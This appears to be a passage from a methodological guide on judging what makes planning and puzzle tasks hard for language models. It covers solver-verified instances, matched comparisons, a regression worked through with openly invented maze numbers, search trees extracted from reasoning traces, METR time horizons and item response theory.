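It helps to decide in advance which result would count against the claim. For the satisfiability formulas, Verma decided beforehand that solver effort would count as a predictor of accuracy only if at least two of the three models scored 20 points higher on the easier formulas and a statistical test supported the difference. A gap under 10 points would count as a rejection. Verma also disclosed two departures from the planned analysis. Posting the plan on a public registry with a date would show whether it came before the results.

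The procedure works only for tasks with exact rules. Katz and colleagues consider the objection that real requests are vague and have shifting goals, so strict tests may penalize useful systems. They reply that researchers should first choose a precise version of the task, because otherwise nobody can check an answer.

### Step 2: check every instance

Researchers should run a solver on every instance before testing any model on it. The solver can find a solution, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A timeout doesn't show whether the instance has a solution, so researchers should not call it unsolvable, and they should report it if they drop it.

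A separate program should then replay each solution under the rules. Debnath and colleagues replayed all 1,006 of their saved plans without a failure. Katz and colleagues warn that checks built into the code for one task may not test whether every action was allowed.

Answer keys and task descriptions also need checking. La Malfa and colleagues noticed that models did well on the calendar questions in Google's Natural Plan benchmark but badly on trip planning, so they read the trip questions by hand. The answer key counted a travel day as a day spent in both cities, which is unrealistic for long trips. Katz and colleagues report that an early version of another benchmark described "get-pop", an action for getting a soda, as getting the population of an object.

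Programs that generate random instances can produce the same instance twice with its objects named differently. If one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test, the test score overstates what the model learned. Renaming the objects in a fixed order before comparing instances will catch many of these copies.

### Step 3: measure each instance

The table lists what to record for every instance. Recording size alone is not enough. For example, Katz and colleagues describe a Blocks World test with 7 to 20 blocks in which no plan has more than 10 steps, so a plan can move at most five blocks, however many there are.

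| Property | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Solution length | Moves in the shortest solution, or in the best one known |
| Branching factor | Average number of legal moves per step, plus the number of possible sequences if it varies a lot |
| Search effort | States or conflicts, counted with two different solvers |
| Chance of guessing | Success rate of a program that plays random legal moves or gives the most common answer |
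| Output length | Tokens in a correct answer, counted the way the model counts them |
| Prompt length | Tokens in the question |

Katz and colleagues say that comparing search effort is meaningful only when the search algorithm is the same. The researcher therefore has to run both solvers on every instance and analyze their counts separately. The solvers should work differently, for instance one that searches blindly and one that estimates the distance to the goal. If a conclusion holds with only one of them, it depends on the choice of solver.

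The solvers also have to suit the task. A* with a reliable distance estimate uses much of its computation to prove that no shorter plan exists, which is unnecessary if any plan counts. For Sudoku and logic grids, where the order of the steps doesn't matter, Katz and colleagues recommend a satisfiability or constraint solver instead of a planner.

The chance of succeeding by guessing is easy to estimate. If a random player never succeeds in 100,000 tries, its true success rate is very likely below 0.003%.

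### Step 4: change one property and match the rest

The cleanest way to match two instances is to make one from the other by changing a single feature, as in the puzzles with the same computation and different wording. When that isn't possible, the researcher can generate many instances of both kinds, measure them, and pair those that are close. Two mazes might count as a pair if their shortest routes differ by no more than 10% and their search effort by no more than 25%. The researcher should report how many instances could not be paired.

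Matching restricts the test to unusual instances. If switches normally make a maze harder to search, the matched set will contain switch mazes that are easier than most and ordinary mazes that are harder than most, so the result may not carry over to typical mazes of either kind.

Planning researchers disagree about whether to test language models on tasks disguised with meaningless or misleading names. Katz and colleagues warn that such names may confuse a model, so the tasks may not test it reliably. Corrêa and colleagues used them anyway, though they otherwise followed the 2025 guidelines. Both positions are reasonable, because the score on a disguised task is a poor measure of planning ability, but comparing it with the score on the original version is a good way to measure how much the model depends on names.

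### Step 5: run a solver and, if possible, people

A reference solver shows whether the task is hard for a program built for it. As with the planners in Blocks World, it should have to solve the same problem as the model. Katz and colleagues also ask researchers to report the whole budget for both the solver and the model, including time, memory, calls to the model and retries.

Testing people is useful mainly for finding ambiguous questions. If people who understand the rules disagree about an answer, the question needs rewording. Human results also show whether a failure is unusual, as long as the report says who was tested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it times are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, so their times would be a poor guide to how most people perform.

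### Step 6: report whole curves

Accuracy should be plotted as a curve against each measured property, with an interval around every point. The intervals matter most where accuracy seems to reach zero, because a model that fails all 25 attempts at some size could still have a true accuracy as high as 13%.

Repeated attempts at the same instance add less information than independent answers would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. A model's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. If attempts at an instance have a correlation of 0.5, ten attempts at each of 100 instances give only about as much information as 180 independent answers. Adding instances is therefore usually better than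 adding attempts.

The report should also count each type of failure separately, such as illegal moves, answers that stop early, answers in the wrong format and answers that hit the token limit. Running the test with at least two token limits shows whether the limit affected the curve.

### A regression for success

Matching is never exact, and it throws instances away. A regression uses all of them and estimates how much each property matters. A suitable formula is

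logit P = a + b1·log(length) + b2·log(search effort) + b3·log(output tokens) + c·condition.

P is the chance that the model solves the instance. Its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P), so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of about 1.4. The condition is 1 for instances with the feature being tested, such as switches, and 0 for the others. With base-2 logarithms of the three measured properties, each b is the change in the logit when its property doubles.

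- a sets the overall level. It is the logit for an ordinary instance with one move, one state searched and one token of output, which is unlikely to exist, so the number has little meaning by itself.
- b1 is the effect of doubling the solution length while search effort and output stay the same. If b1 is −0.4, each doubling multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67.
- b2 is the effect of doubling the search effort. A value near zero means that the solver's work has little to do with the model's success.
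- b3 is the effect of doubling the number of tokens in a correct answer.
- c is the gap that remains between the two kinds of instance once the other three properties are equal. The original claim is about c.

It is hard to estimate b1 and b3 separately because longer solutions take more text. If every move takes 10 tokens, the number of output tokens is always 10 times the number of moves, and the two effects cannot be separated however much data the researcher collects. The researcher has to vary the output length while keeping the solution the same, for example by asking for the same solutions in a short and a long notation.

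The straight-line form is also only an approximation. Suppose a model makes an error on each move with a small constant probability and nothing else matters. Doubling the length then has an effect of about −0.7 where the model nearly always succeeds, about −1 where it succeeds half the time, and more negative still where it usually fails. In that case, a measured total effect of length and output near −1 is what simple slips would produce, and would not be evidence of a collapse. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, and the curve predicted results better.

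They also tested their formulas on data they hadn't used for fitting. They split METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted on four and predicted the fifth. A researcher can run the same test with and without c. If the formula predicts new instances just as well without c, the results don't support the claim that the feature causes extra trouble.

### An example with invented numbers

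In an invented example, a model solves 80% of 200 ordinary mazes and 40% of 200 mazes with switches. The gap is 40 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31 to 49. This gap alone doesn't show that the model can't handle switches.

The switch mazes also have longer routes and need more search. Their original prompt requires the new position after every move, which doubles the number of tokens per move. The researcher runs both answer formats on both kinds of maze and fits the regression. The table shows the estimated effect of each property, using one typical maze of each kind to keep the arithmetic simple.

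| Property | Ordinary maze | Switch maze | Doublings | Coefficient | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution length | 16 moves | 32 moves | 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Search effort | 64 states | 1,024 states | 4 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Output tokens | 160 | 640 | 2 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Switches | No | Yes | | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Total | | | | | −1.79 |

An 80% chance is a logit of 1.39. Subtracting the total of 1.79 gives −0.40, which is a 40% chance, so the total accounts for the whole gap. Search effort accounts for about 45% of the gap and the switches themselves for about 22%.

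A switch maze with the same length, search effort and output as the ordinary one would have a logit of 1.39 − 0.39 = 1.00, or a 73% chance of being solved. Controlling for these factors shrinks the gap from 40 points to 7. Among mazes that the model solves about half the time, the same coefficient lowers the success rate by about 10 points, so it is better to report the curve than a single adjusted gap.

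The researcher then checks this by generating new mazes and matching them into 60 pairs with 32-move routes, 256 search states and 320 output tokens. The model solves 37 of the ordinary mazes and 31 of the switch mazes, a gap of 10 points. But the confidence interval for the gap runs from about −8 to 28 points, so 60 pairs are too few to tell whether the switches matter. Detecting a true gap of 10 points reliably would take about 380 mazes of each kind.

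The remaining claim is that switches may lower the odds of success by about a third. This is much weaker than the claim that models cannot handle switches, and confirming it would take more mazes.

### Finding a solution and writing it out

The regression treats output length as a number, but it can't show whether the model knew the solution and failed to write it down. Katz and colleagues call the general problem capability entanglement, meaning that one score mixes several skills, such as reading the question, planning and formatting the answer. They recommend controlled variants that isolate each skill. For a puzzle, the researcher can give the model the same instances in four versions.

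| Version | What the model still has to do | What a higher score than for the full list suggests |
|---|---|---|
| List all the moves | Find the solution, track the position and write every move | |
| Write a program that prints the moves | Find a method and express it as code | The model had trouble carrying out the method |
| Give the next move from a stated position | Choose one move | The model had trouble tracking the position |
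| List all the moves, with a method in the prompt | Follow the method, track the position and write every move | The model had trouble finding a method |

Letting a model answer by writing a program makes the test easier, because the computer may do the searching. A short program that tries every route will solve any small maze, so writing one shows only that the model understood the rules. The researcher should record whether each program searches or applies a direct method, and can limit how many states it may examine. A program that uses a direct method and stays within that limit is stronger evidence that the model knows how to solve the puzzle.

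In the one-move version, any move that keeps the puzzle solvable should count as correct, unless the task asks for the shortest solution. The test positions should come from all parts of the solution, with a separate score for each part. In Checker Jumping, models were nearly perfect on most steps and usually wrong on a few, and an average score would hide this difference.

A method in the prompt has to be a direct one, unlike the backtracking search that the Apple team supplied for Checker Jumping.

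If a model fails only when it has to list all the moves, it has trouble carrying out many steps without error. If it fails to choose even one move when the prompt includes a direct method, it has probably misunderstood the rules or the notation, and the test doesn't show whether it can search.

### Extracting a model's search from its reasoning

Researchers can also examine how a model searched. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 models play four-in-a-row against one another. Players take turns placing a piece in any empty cell of a 4×9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. They analyzed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning was available.

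GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves the model had considered. The team compared 140 of these trees with trees a person had drawn from the same traces. The paired trees had the same search depth in 98.6% of cases and matched completely in 75%, and most mismatches were small.

Models with larger search trees won more games. One model, gpt-oss-120b, also built larger trees and won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. The number of first moves a model considered (the breadth of its search) predicted how often it won, and depth added nothing to the prediction after allowing for breadth. On average, the models looked between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, compared with 4 to 6 for people in an earlier study.

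Chen and colleagues then tested which parts of the tree affected the choice of move. In every model tested, a formula that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted the model's choices better than one that used the whole tree. In three models, they also deleted parts of the reasoning and had the model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the passages about the move itself and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference.

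These results show why the search an instance requires and the search a model performs should be measured separately. Two models can have the same accuracy on a puzzle that requires looking six moves ahead, even if one failed because it looked only two moves ahead and the other because it looked six ahead but ignored what it found.

The study is limited to one game, and its 14 models are too few to separate depth from breadth with much confidence, since models that searched more widely also tended to search more deeply. The comparison with humans is rough because the human search depths come from a statistical model of people's moves, not from anything they wrote. The study leaves out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini because their developers publish only summaries of the models' reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep analysis may be sensible if a model's picture of the board gets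 less reliable with each imagined move.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

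The calculation is a regression with human time t as the only measure of difficulty:

logit P = α − β·log₂(t).

Each model has its own α. At the 50% horizon the logit is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). For example, a model with α = 3 and β = 0.6 would have a horizon of 2^5 = 32 minutes.

Human time is easy to understand and makes very different tasks comparable, but it combines the properties that the procedure is meant to separate. A person might spend an hour writing out the 1,023 moves of a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi, or an hour finding the few moves that solve a hard Sokoban puzzle. Measured by human time, the two tasks are equally difficult, although a model could fail at them for different reasons.

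Human completion time is an uneven measure of difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also note that METR found only a weak link between human completion time and model success on video understanding tasks.

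Human times are hard to measure for long tasks. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, estimated that errors in the human times would change the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the times were consistently off by as much as people differ from one another, each horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Human time is therefore better for following a trend than for explaining why a model fails on a particular puzzle.

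### Difficulty inferred from success

Item response theory, which test designers use for school exams, needs no solver or stopwatch. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker together, from who answered what correctly. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the simplest version, the Rasch model, as

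logit P = θ − b,

where θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. A common extension lets some questions distinguish strong test takers from weak ones better than others do.

This method measures what is hard for language models, but a solver may not. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks labeled by human judgment, where people's ratings mostly reflect what people find hard.

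One objection is that the reasoning is circular, as it is with any difficulty measure based on the models' own successes and failures. The difficulty estimate b also depends on which models took the test. If they all learned from much the same text, an unfamiliar puzzle will look hard even if it takes very little computation.

There are also few test takers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there can be few models compared with the number of questions, and that asking the same model again does not add a test taker. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can get more information from each model by recording the probability it gives to the correct option instead of only whether it chose that option.

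Researchers can avoid the circularity by treating b as the quantity to explain. They can estimate b from one group of models, measure how well solution length, search effort and output length predict it, and then test the result on models outside the group. Nguyen and Fithian similarly describe METR's method as linking difficulty inferred from success to an outside measure. The measured properties help explain why the instances with high inferred difficulty are hard for models.

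### When a control removes the ability itself

Controlling for search effort makes no sense if the claim is that a model can't search. Statisticians call this over-control, because a comparison that holds search effort equal would find no gap even if the model searched badly.

In the maze example, the right analysis depends on the claim. If the claim is about understanding how switches work, search effort is a confound and the adjusted gap is 7 points. If the claim is about looking ahead, and switches make mazes harder because they require looking ahead, the researcher should not control for search effort and would match only solution length and output. The expected chance of solving a switch maze would then be 55%, which leaves a gap of 25 points.

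That gap still doesn't prove that an ability is missing, because more search is more work for any solver. The researcher needs to compare the model with a solver that has the same resources. If the model may write 64,000 tokens and needs about 50 to describe each state, it can examine about 1,280 states. A solver that stops after 1,280 states will solve the typical switch maze, which needs 1,024, and fail on any that needs 2,000. If the model's accuracy falls at about the same point as the solver's, its search is about as good as the budget allows. If it falls much earlier, the model is searching poorly, and the distance between the two accuracy curves measures how poorly.

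The same applies to output length. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can work steadily for a thousand steps shouldn't control for the number of steps.

### If no measure predicts what models find hard

Solver effort did not predict how well models did on satisfiability formulas, and the best measures of difficulty for people differ from puzzle to puzzle. A reasonable objection to matching instances on such measures is that they may not predict performance.

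Matching on an irrelevant measure does little harm beyond reducing the number of usable instances, but leaving out a relevant one can produce a false conclusion. The regression also doesn't assume that solver effort matters. If solver effort doesn't matter, b2 will be close to zero, which is a useful result because it suggests that the model isn't solving the puzzle the way the solver does.

The more serious risk is false confidence, because the coefficient c includes every difference between the two kinds of instance that the formula leaves out, and familiarity is usually one of them. Matching length and search effort will not help if one puzzle appears in thousands of textbooks and the other is new. The researcher can reduce this problem by adding renamed versions of both puzzles or by making both puzzles new. Even then, c is best described as an unexplained gap, not as the size of a missing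 ability.

### What it costs

The maze study needs 15,200 answers, because it has two kinds of maze, 380 mazes of each kind, four versions of each maze and five attempts at each version. At 10,000 tokens per answer, that is 152 million tokens, or about $1,500 if a million tokens cost $10. Having ten people spend ten minutes on each of 40 mazes would add about 67 hours of participants' time. A company could easily cover this, but some individual researchers would find it a large budget.

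The most useful checks are also the cheapest, and all of them take place before the first call to a model: proving that an instance has a solution, counting the states that a solver examines, simulating random guesses, and counting the tokens in a correct answer. They would have caught the River Crossing puzzles with no solution and the NLGraph problems that needed almost no search. A researcher with little money can leave out the human baseline and some of the extra versions, then reduce the number of attempts per instance rather than the number of instances.
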